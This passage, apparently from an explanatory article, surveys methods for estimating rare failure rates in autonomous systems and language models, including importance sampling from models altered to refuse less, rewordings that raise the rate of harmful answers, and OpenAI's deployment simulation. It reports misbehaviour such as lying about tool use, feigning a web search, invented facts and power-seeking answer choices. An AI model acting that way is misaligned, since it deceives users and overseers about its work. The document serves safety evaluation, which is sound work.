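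Splitting can miss failure modes too. Suppose the route to one kind of failure passes through cases that make up only 1 in 100,000 of those at an early level. A population of 5,400 will probably contain none of them, and later levels only multiply the cases already there. The score can also mislead if a system fails on one exact input and behaves normally on everything similar, because there are no near misses for splitting to follow.

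### Using stress tests to build the proposal

Adaptive stress testing is another way to find a proposal. Once it finds a likely failure, the tester can centre the proposal on that failure and draw variations. *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* notes that knowing the most likely failure approximately is often enough, because the random draws also cover nearby points.

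In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) at NASA trained an agent to choose, in any state of the simulation, the disturbance most likely to lead to failure. They reported in a presentation that such an agent produced near collisions in 97% of runs against ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones. To estimate the real probability of failure, they centre the natural distribution of disturbances on the agent's choice, mix in some of the original distribution, and reweight the results.

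They tested the estimate on a problem with a known answer. An aircraft approaches a runway slightly off the centre line, random gusts push it sideways in each of ten steps, and it fails if it lands too far to either side. The probability of failure is 4.0 in 10 trillion. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million sampled runs, the estimate was 3.3 in 10 trillion, with a standard error of 1.4. Direct sampling would take about 2.5 trillion runs to produce one failure.

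The estimate is within one standard error of the truth, but the standard error is probably too small. Lipkis and Agogino changed only the distribution of the gusts and drew the starting positions from the reference distribution. The starting position accounts for 53% of the variance in where the aircraft lands, so in a typical failure the aircraft starts about 5.4 standard deviations off the centre line. On average, ten million draws contain fewer than one start that extreme. Much of the failure probability therefore comes from starts that the test probably never sampled. A proposal that also shifted the starting positions would have sampled them.

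The agent found failures on both sides of the runway. If it had found only those on the left, the proposal would have given an estimate of about half the true probability, as in the bell-curve example. The underestimate can be much larger when there are many failure modes, as in the toy system with 2,001 failing paths.

When the search finds several failures, Lipkis and Agogino choose one at random at the start of each run and draw variations on it throughout the run. Choosing again at every step would mix gusts from the left with gusts from the right, which would largely cancel out. Near-copies remain a problem, because ten failures from a stress test may all belong to a single mode. Lipkis and Agogino also report that undertrained agents consistently produced estimates that were too low.

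Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, train several proposals together to match the whole distribution of failures, so that learning doesn't settle on a single mode, rather than rewarding an agent for the most likely failure. On a simulated pendulum that a controller has to keep upright, adaptive stress testing concentrated on one way of falling, while their method reproduced the range of failures. John Duchi, one of O'Kelly's co-authors, and his colleagues developed a method that both searches for failures and estimates their rate, and proved guarantees about its efficiency. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, also combine search and estimation, using real driving data from self-driving cars.

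Lipkis and Agogino's *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) presents a later version of the NASA method that replaces importance sampling because its results were too unstable. The new version starts from a failure that stress testing has found and makes repeated small random changes to it, much as splitting does. It then estimates the logarithm of the failure probability by gradually moving from the reference distribution to one that contains only failures. On a drone problem with a true probability of 9.9 in a trillion, about 10 million runs gave an estimate of 8.6 in a trillion, with a standard error equivalent to a factor of 1.8 in either direction. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates of the logarithm were on average slightly too high, so not every rare-event method errs low. But this problem had only one failure mode, and when there are several,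 a chain of small changes that starts in one may never reach the others.

Because a proposal can miss failures without any sign in the data, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) suggest taking the upper bound on the failure probability from direct sampling, even if it finds no failure. For the runway, 10 million runs without a failure would give an upper bound of 3 in 10 million, nearly a million times the importance sampling estimate. The tester would need some other reason to believe that the true probability was near the lower figure, such as knowing that an aircraft can only miss the runway to the left or to the right.

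## Estimating how often a language model produces a rare harmful output

Sampling 10,000 answers to a request is usually enough to reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand answers, but not one that happens once in a million. Angell and colleagues sampled that many answers from Llama-3.1-8B for each of 313 harmful requests and found at least one harmful answer for 74% of the requests. For each of the other 26%, finding none shows only that the elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer is harmful, is probably below 3 in 10,000. To measure these probabilities with fewer answers, they used importance sampling.

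### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues altered the tested model's internal computations so that it refused less often, and used this altered version as the proposal. They sampled answers from it, had a judge label them, and gave each harmful answer the importance weight p/q, where p is the answer's probability under the original model and q is its probability under the proposal.

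Suppose the altered model answers a request harmfully half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. Then 500 draws contain about 250 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/5,000, and the estimate is (250 × 1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Direct sampling would take 10,000 draws on average to produce one harmful answer.

Real weights are far less even, because the weight of an answer is a product over all its tokens:

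w = p(y₁)/q(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁)/q(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1})/q(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1})

If the original model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability 10% higher than the proposal does, the answer's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. If each probability is 10% lower instead, the weight is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1/38,000. One answer of the first kind would count as much as about 500 million of the second.

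Angell and colleagues limited the weights in two ways. They mixed some of the original model's probabilities into the proposal at every token, and after a set number of tokens they let the original model finish the answer. From that point on, p and q are equal, so every ratio is 1. If the mixture is half and half, no single ratio can exceed 2, so with a switch after ten tokens no weight can exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Switching to the original model partway through presumably works because a model that has started to comply with a request tends to continue. They used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of the alteration, the mixture and the switching point, then used the same settings for all requests.

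Most estimates from 500 to 1,000 draws per request agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples, which is 10 to 20 times as many. The method also worked for two milder faults, inventing facts and telling users what they want to hear. On 20 leading questions for each fault, it was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped most where the fault was rarest.

The comparison on harmful requests left out every request for which direct sampling had found no harmful answers, so it tested the method only on elicitation probabilities of roughly 1 in 10,000 or more. The method also produces much smaller estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, which direct sampling cannot check. Such an estimate will be far too low if the altered model seldom gives the kind of harmful answer that the original would give.

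Angell and colleagues tested models that answer immediately, in a single exchange. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning first, and the weight must then include every token of it. Even a steady difference of 1% per token compounds to a factor of about 440 million over 2,000 tokens. The formula still holds for such models, but the same savings are unlikely unless the proposal matches the original much more closely. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

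### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues could study many more prompts because each estimate took less computation. They had another language model, Grok-3, reword each request in 25 ways without trying to get around the tested models' safety training. Grok-3 refused to reword four of the requests, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewordings.

Rewording a request often changed its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For a request about demeaning someone because of their gender, Phi-4's estimate rose from 5 in a trillion for the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 for the most dangerous rewording, a factor of 300 million. Some of that increase is probably error, since nobody could check the smaller number and the highest of 25 estimates tends to be an overestimate. But Angell and colleagues confirmed the general effect by sampling 100 answers to each version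 of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and 61% in their most dangerous rewording. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

A benchmark with one wording per request can therefore be badly misleading about the request. Suppose 24 of 25 wordings of a request each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10 million, and the last has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The average is about 4 in 100,000, or 400 times the typical value, and a tester who picked one wording at random would miss the dangerous one 96% of the time.

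Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among new queries. If F is the share of test queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − Fⁿ

If 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability above one in ten, the chance that 100 new queries include at least one such query is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. When F was computed from 30% of the rewordings, the predictions closely matched the other 70%.

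This was an easy test because the rewordings were split at random. With 25 versions of each request, almost every "new" query reworded a request already in the test set. The result shows that the formula can predict how a model responds to new wordings of familiar requests. Users also make requests that no tester thought of, and the formula assumes that these requests come from the same distribution as the test queries.

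### Training the proposal for rarer events

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tries to estimate the probability of much rarer events, down to about 1 in a billion. Its proposal distribution is a copy of the model with trainable changes to its parameters. Training rewards the copy for making the event more likely and penalises it for departing from the original model's token probabilities. The penalty grows when the importance weights become too uneven, which discourages the copy from repeating the same few examples of the event.

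The study's 319 events are harmless. In most of them, a particular token appears somewhere in the 10 to 50 tokens that follow a prompt such as "Once upon a time". The researchers chose such events because they could find the correct probability by another method. They had the original model write about a million texts and, at every step before the token appeared, recorded the probability that the token would come next. They then added up these probabilities within each text and averaged the sums over all the texts to get the probability of the event. Every text contributes to the average, even if the token never appears in any of them. The rarest event the study reports for GPT-2 Small's 50-token texts had a probability of 4 in a billion, which this method measured with a standard error of less than 1%.

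For GPT-2 Small events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the trained proposals were on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation used to train them. With only 128 draws from a trained proposal, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 15 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. That is accurate enough to tell a risk of 1 in a billion from one of 1 in a million, but not reliably from one of 1 in 100 million.

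The gains were smaller for Gemma-2, the larger of the two models at 2.6 billion parameters, and for events that required three tokens. For three tokens in a fixed order, with a probability of about 1 in 800,000, the trained proposal was 35 times as efficient as direct sampling. For three tokens in any order, with a probability of about 1 in 270,000, it was 11 times as efficient. These events are more common than the single-token ones, which accounts for some of the difference. Training takes the same amount of computation however rare the event is, so for a three-token event that occurred once in 400 texts, direct sampling needed only about one-sixtieth as much computation.

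Extending the method to harmful answers requires a training signal that rises as harm becomes more likely. For a token, the signal is its probability. No such formula exists for harm, and a signal that covers only some kinds of harm will leave the others out of the estimate. The researchers suggest rewarding a necessary condition for the failure instead. For example, if the failure is an AI agent gaining elevated permissions and deleting important data, training could reward any deletion command. The proposal would then produce many harmless deletions, which waste some draws, but it would still cover the failures. In a small test, accuracy fell as the mismatch between the signal and the event grew.

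### Markov chains and extrapolation

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov chain, in which each text is a modified version of the last, instead of building a proposal model. The program cuts a text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours texts with a high score. It then corrects for this preference to recover the original probabilities. The experiments measured qualities such as the readability of children's stories written by a small model.

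The researchers behind *Iterative Unalignment* ran both methods on five single-token events. The table gives the probabilities per 100 million texts.

| Correct value | Trained proposal | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| 61,594 | 61,927 | 60,048 |
| 1,146 | 748 | 740 |
| 178 | 242 | 0 |
| 11.8 | 9.4 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 0 |

The Markov chain did about as well as the trained proposal on the two more common events and never found the other three. Chains can fail like this and still pass the standard check of whether several chains agree, because chains that have all missed the event agree perfectly. The developers of the competing method ran this comparison, and they gave the chain somewhat more computing time but did not tune it for each event. A better score or longer chains might have found more.

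A tester could also avoid using weights and chains by building a series of models between the less safe version and the original. The tester would measure failure rates by direct sampling in the models that still fail often, then extend the trend to the original. If three equally spaced models fail 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, the next should fail about 0.01% of the time. But this assumes that the trend continues where nobody has observed a failure. The extrapolated rate will be too high if the last step towards the original blocks the failure completely, and too low if the original has a way of failing that the less safe models lack.

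### Rare failures across many prompts

All these methods hold the prompt fixed and look for rare answers, whereas *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* looks for rare prompts that a model answers wrongly. Its nine arithmetic templates have blanks for names and numbers, and each yields about 100,000 problems. The researchers asked each model every question several times and counted a failure if the majority answer was wrong. This keeps most random slips out of the count, so a user who asks only once will see more errors than the count suggests.

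The remaining failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about coffee, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the recipe called for one cup of water, because the model unnecessarily converted cups into teaspoons. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

The cross-entropy method uses this pattern by learning, for each blank, which values lead to failures. In the best case, importance sampling from the learned distribution needed 156 times fewer runs than direct sampling to reach the same precision. For every other combination of model and template, the reduction was at most about 17-fold, and a few showed no reduction because their failures were spread more evenly.

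Despite the title, most of the failure rates the paper discusses are well above the 0.001% that five nines allows. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%. These results are still useful because both models would appear nearly perfect on an ordinary benchmark. For combinations in which a million draws produced no failure, the paper gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 5.3 in a million, which would meet the five-nines standard. But to save computing, the researchers drew the answers from a stored pool of 16 to 40 per problem, so these were not a million independent trials.

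Arithmetic templates make the task easier in two ways that do not apply to harmful requests. A program can check the answer, and the blanks divide the prompts into parts that the cross-entropy method can learn separately.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method that doesn't use templates. It starts with 200 random numbers drawn from bell curves. A fixed formula turns these into 40 points in the embedding space of a small surrogate model, and the program replaces each point with the nearest token. This produces a 40-token prompt, usually one that no person would write. The prompts have a known distribution because the random numbers do.

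RareTrap then applies splitting, with the length of the model's answer as the score. In the test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, a failure was an answer of 20,000 tokens or more. The longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers had at least 878 tokens. Small changes to the random numbers behind those prompts produced a new set, whose longest tenth had at least 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next set had at least 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore

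0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs, in which direct sampling would have produced about one failure. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, had an estimated failure probability of 1.3%. In nearly all of its failures, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance and the user would have received no text at all.

GPT-5.4's rate is about 39 times Claude's, but the two rates are not fully comparable because the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the original prompts to Claude before it could answer them at length. If none of the blocked prompts count as failures, Claude's rate on the remaining 27% is about 0.12%, and GPT-5.4's rate is about 11 times that. Overlong answers also raise costs more than they cause harm, and Eshra and colleagues did not test either model for dangerous content.

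They warn that their results should be read as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The measured failure rate depends heavily on how the prompts are built. When they built prompts from the embeddings of the tested model, Nemotron Nano 9B, 54.5% of its answers were too long, compared with only 0.9% when they used the embeddings of the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Neither distribution of prompts resembles what users type. The probabilities are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts, or one model before and after a repair.

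The accuracy of the estimates is also uncertain for the rarest failures. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, and each time the average of five RareTrap runs fell within direct sampling's 95% interval. They did not validate estimates of much smaller probabilities.

### Proven lower bounds and statistical upper bounds

Every estimate so far could be too high or too low. Nazeri and colleagues get a lower bound by adding up the harmful answers they find, and this bound is certain to hold if the judge's labels are correct.

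The program finds harmful answers by searching a tree of all possible answers. Each possible first token is a branch from the root, each possible second token is a branch from a first token, and so on. If the judge labels the beginning of an answer harmful, the program adds the probability of that beginning to the total and doesn't explore that branch further, because every continuation counts as harmful too.

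Suppose a model starts its answer with "Sure" once in 1,000 times, and the next word is then a banned ingredient 2% of the time. The probability of an answer that begins this way is 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 in 100,000, so the model's overall probability of failure is at least that high.

The program chooses which branch to search next by combining each branch's probability with a measure of how closely the model's internal state resembles its state during harmful answers. If this measure is inaccurate, the search is slower and the bound is lower, but the bound is still valid. In one test, the search found that Phi-4 consistently gave harmful answers after a rare opening token, a pattern that direct sampling would almost never have revealed.

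The rule that every continuation of a harmful beginning is harmful works for a list of banned words, but less well for a judge that reads whole answers, because a text that starts dangerously may turn out to be a warning. The bounds also apply only to the sampling settings used in the test. Nazeri and colleagues let the model choose only among the 10 or 20 most probable tokens at each step, and a service with other settings has different output probabilities.

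In the four experiments, the lower bounds ranged from zero to 1.3 in a million, and the upper bounds, from direct sampling, ranged from 3.8% to 28%. The upper bounds were so high mainly because the budget of 1,000 tokens allowed few complete answers, in one case only about 11. Sampling more answers without finding a harmful one would lower them, but as statistical bounds they would still have some chance of being wrong.

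In principle, the tree could also provide a proven upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer. If the search has found complete, harmless answers with a total probability of 98%, harmful answers can make up at most the other 2%. But proving a bound of 1 in a million would require finding harmless answers with a total probability of 99.9999%. The search might come close if the model nearly always refuses in the same short sentence, but it will not if the model words its refusals in countless ways, because each wording has a tiny probability.

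### When the judge errs more often than the model

For the rarest failures, the judge can cause more error than the sampling. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million times, and a judge flags every harmful answer but also 1 in 10,000 harmless ones. In 10 million answers, the judge would flag about 10 harmful answers and 1,000 harmless ones. About 99% of the flagged answers would be false alarms, and the measured failure rate would be about 101 in a million instead of 1.

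A larger sample does not help, because the measured rate only settles more firmly on the wrong value. If t is the true rate, s the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

m = s × t + f × (1 − t)

A tester who knows s and f can solve this for t, but must know f very precisely. To measure a true rate of 1 in a million to within 10%, the error in f must be no more than about 1 in 10 million. When f is 1 in 10,000, measuring it that precisely takes about 10 billion answers that someone has correctly labelled harmless.

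Having people check the answers the judge flags is more practical. In the example, they would read 1,010 answers instead of 10 million. They would have to be very careful, because wrongly confirming 1% of the false alarms would add 10 harmless answers to the 10 harmful ones and double the estimate. A second automatic judge would reduce the false alarms to 1 in 100 million answers if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, but the two judges would probably misread many of the same answers.

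Importance sampling changes how these mistakes appear. Suppose the less safe version refuses a request 10% of the time and the original model nearly always does. A typical refusal then has a weight of about 10. In 1,000 draws there are about 100 refusals, and the chance that the judge wrongly flags any of them is about 1%. So in about 99% of tests, false alarms on refusals don't affect the estimate, and in the other 1%, a single false alarm raises it by 10/1,000, or one percentage point. A tester who sees such a jump should read the answer with the largest weight before believing the result. False alarms on harmless answers that comply with the request are harder to notice, because the less safe version produces many such answers and their weights are similar to those of real failures.

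Angell and colleagues used a small language model to judge answers to harmful requests. It scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and that a capable enough misaligned system could cause harm that a judge does not detect.

If a judge catches only half of the harmful answers of every kind, it halves the estimate, which is a small error compared with the factor of 15 for the rarest token events. But if the judge misses one kind of harm completely, importance sampling makes the problem worse, because testers use the judge's labels to choose the proposal and will tend to pick one that seldom produces that kind.

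If the judge overlooks harmful answers, the lower bound of Nazeri and colleagues remains valid, since finding them could only raise it, but an upper bound from direct sampling can fall below the true probability. If the judge flags harmless answers as harmful, the upper bound remains valid, though higher than necessary, but the lower bound can rise above the true probability.

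## From a test sample to a deployment: extrapolated and simulated failure rates

After release, a model receives far more prompts than it did in testing, and users may send different kinds. To account for the larger number, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, extrapolate from the most dangerous test prompts to the even more dangerous ones a bigger sample would contain. OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model, counts the failures, and compares the count with failures in real use after release.

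### A line through the ten highest scores

One answer per prompt would reveal almost nothing about rare failures, so Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability p of every test prompt and convert it to a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, from about −3.0 when p is one in a billion to −0.8 when p is one in ten and 2.3 when p is nine in ten.

The next step is to estimate how rare each high score is. The usual estimate for the i-th highest of m scores is that a share S = i/(m + 1) of all prompts would score higher. S is the survival probability. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them by least squares:

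log S = aψ + b

The score that one prompt in n exceeds has a survival probability of 1/n. Setting log S to −log n and solving for ψ gives the forecast

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns this score back into a probability.

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 prompts, and the fitted line passes through an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ for one prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. The two scores are −2.91 and −2.22, so a is −3.32 and b is −14.28. For n = 100,000, log n is 11.51 and the forecast score is −0.83, which gives a probability of 0.1. A quicker way to get this result is to note that, along a straight line, every tenfold increase in n divides the exponent by the same number. Here that number is 2, so the exponent goes from 8 at n = 100 to 4, 2 and then 1 at n = 100,000.

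If the tester had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, almost certainly none would have been harmful. Yet by this forecast, the worst of 100,000 such prompts would produce a harmful answer about 10% of the time.

### Why the line might be straight

The idea comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in large samples. Its central theorem says that if the distribution of the highest of n independent draws, suitably rescaled, converges as n grows, the limit has one of only three forms. One arises from heavy tails, where extremely large values keep appearing, and another from tails that end at a maximum value. The third, between these two, is the Gumbel distribution, whose survival probability falls exponentially at high values, so the logarithm of that probability falls along a straight line.

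Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel form by analogy with training. A language model's average loss, which is also a negative log probability, falls as a power of the amount of training. Drawing more prompts and keeping the most dangerous one is a kind of optimisation too, so the negative log of that prompt's elicitation probability might also follow a power law. This analogy is a reason to try the line, not proof that it is right.

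Even within the Gumbel class, many tails are only roughly straight, including the bell curve's. One draw in 100 exceeds 2.33 standard deviations, and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. A line through these points puts the one-in-100,000 level at 4.62, fairly close to the true 4.26, but it puts the one-in-a-billion level at 7.67, when the true value is 6.00. A method that does well in a check over two orders of magnitude can therefore still be badly wrong over six.

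### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities.

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. In the example, the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 0.1.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, 1 prompt in 100,000 exceeds a threshold of 0.1.
- *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

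If the line in the example held for all prompts, the aggregate risk for 100,000 of them would be a little over 40%, even though the worst one typically causes a failure only 10% of the time. The aggregate risk is higher because many slightly less dangerous prompts add to it, and because the sample may include a much more dangerous one. Aggregate risk is the measure most closely tied to the failure probability P, since it averages 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ for n randomly drawn prompts.

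### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts asking for information about it. Jones and colleagues then split these prompts at random into small test sets and large simulated deployments, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

Sampling enough answers to measure tiny probabilities would have taken too much computation, so most of the experiments used a proxy, the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. The model can compute this in a single pass, but the proxy doesn't count answers that give the same information in other words. Some forecasts used the probability of the sentence's key word given the words before it. This probability is higher, but it is realistic only if an attacker can write the beginning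 of the model's answer.

With 900 test prompts and 90,000 deployment prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average.

The table compares the average errors, in orders of magnitude, of the line and a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores (a log-normal model of −log p).

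| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line also underestimated the worst-query risk less often than the bell curve did, in 34% of cases compared with 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

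In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, but this test used behaviours common enough to measure by sampling, which left less room for error. Assuming that the highest probability in the test would remain the highest in deployment gave an average error of 0.47 orders of magnitude.

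They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions that set it up for a job. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.06 orders of magnitude, half the bell curve's error. Answers to such questions may not predict what a model does when it can act freely.

In all these experiments, and in Angell and colleagues' predictions for new rewordings, the test and deployment prompts came from the same source.

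### Later tests of the line

The method did worse on prompts from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. Forecasts from 44 test prompts were too low for all eleven models tested. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true value was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

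This was a hard test, because the ten highest of 44 scores include several from ordinary prompts. With more prompts, the error could be in the opposite direction. For one small model and deployments ten times the size of the test set, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low on average, those from 5,000 slightly too high, and those from 25,000 clearly too high. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by adding a fixed margin.

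Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions that can fail: that the tail is straight, and that the test set contains the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts were attacks that a program had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line is extrapolated from the milder prompts alone and misses this failure mode.

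They also show that a line through ten scores, using the usual estimates of S, is too high on average when the tail is exactly straight. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until the line predicts its worst failures well. In two artificial settings, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and 60. On WildChat, the models from their first attempts answered ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. A gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3 and left the models usable.

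It is hard to tell from a small sample whether a tail is straight. Statisticians describe a tail's shape by an index that is zero for an exponential tail, positive for a heavy one and negative for one that ends at a maximum value. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated this index for the toxicity of models' answers. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28, and the data passed a standard test of fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

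An index estimated from ten scores has a standard error of about 0.3 by the formula Zhou uses. In the earlier example, the straight line gave a worst-query risk of 10% for 100,000 prompts. A tail through the same two points would give 0.4% with an index of −0.3 and 86% with an index of 0.3. Ten scores are too few to distinguish these cases, so the forecast depends heavily on the theoretical argument for a straight tail. Zhou provides some indirect support for it, finding indices between −0.18 and 0 for four models after converting toxicity to log-odds, but those were scores of single answers, not elicitation probabilities.

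### Replaying past conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation. The method samples recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next answer. A judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, then labels each answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to inventing facts. The share of answers with a given label is the forecast of how common that misbehaviour will be after release. This is direct sampling, with the previous model's traffic as the reference distribution.

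The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attachments and some other traffic, so the rates may not apply to what it excluded.

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before OpenAI released the model. Six weeks later, after the release, they registered new forecasts from an improved simulation. They did this a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so nobody could have adjusted the forecasts to fit the results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

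OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. If a misbehaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 answers, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.7. The same summary gives the largest errors as roughly a factor of ten, but Williams and colleagues report an error factor of 21 for GPT-5.4. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as incidents per 100,000 answers.

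| Misbehaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

(In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search.)

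Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low.

Averaged over all 20 misbehaviours, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. But when a rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of 11 cases. Across three releases, it also predicted the direction of such changes in 12 of 13 cases involving disallowed content. OpenAI's standard test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, got 7 of the 13 right.

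The same judge labelled the simulated and the real answers, so its mistakes affect both rates. Close agreement between the rates shows only that the simulation predicts the judge's labels.

### When the prompts change after release

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different prompts, or because the simulation differs from the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The prompts then matched real use, so apart from sampling error, any difference came from flaws in the simulation, such as a search tool that behaved differently. These flaws caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

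That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out about three months apart and served the same product. A model with new tools or much greater abilities might attract different requests, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would carry over. Even for a single model, the rates varied considerably from week to week, though OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

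When failures are rare, even a tiny change in the mix of prompts can matter. Suppose that after release, two prompts in a million are of a new kind that always makes the model fail. A test sample of a few thousand prompts would probably include none of them, but a service with a billion prompts a day would have 2,000 extra failures a day. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that two sets of prompts can be arbitrarily similar by common overall measures, yet have highest risk scores that are arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment. When they took test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and deployment prompts from the other kinds, the typical error rose from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude. People who deliberately adapt their prompts to the model would make forecasting even harder.

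### Coding agents and public data

Simulation is harder for agents, which may call hundreds of tools in one task. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its coding agent.

As a check, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. At first, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier tool calls and read-only network services. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 also gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. The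 study includes forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but doesn't compare them with how it behaved after release.

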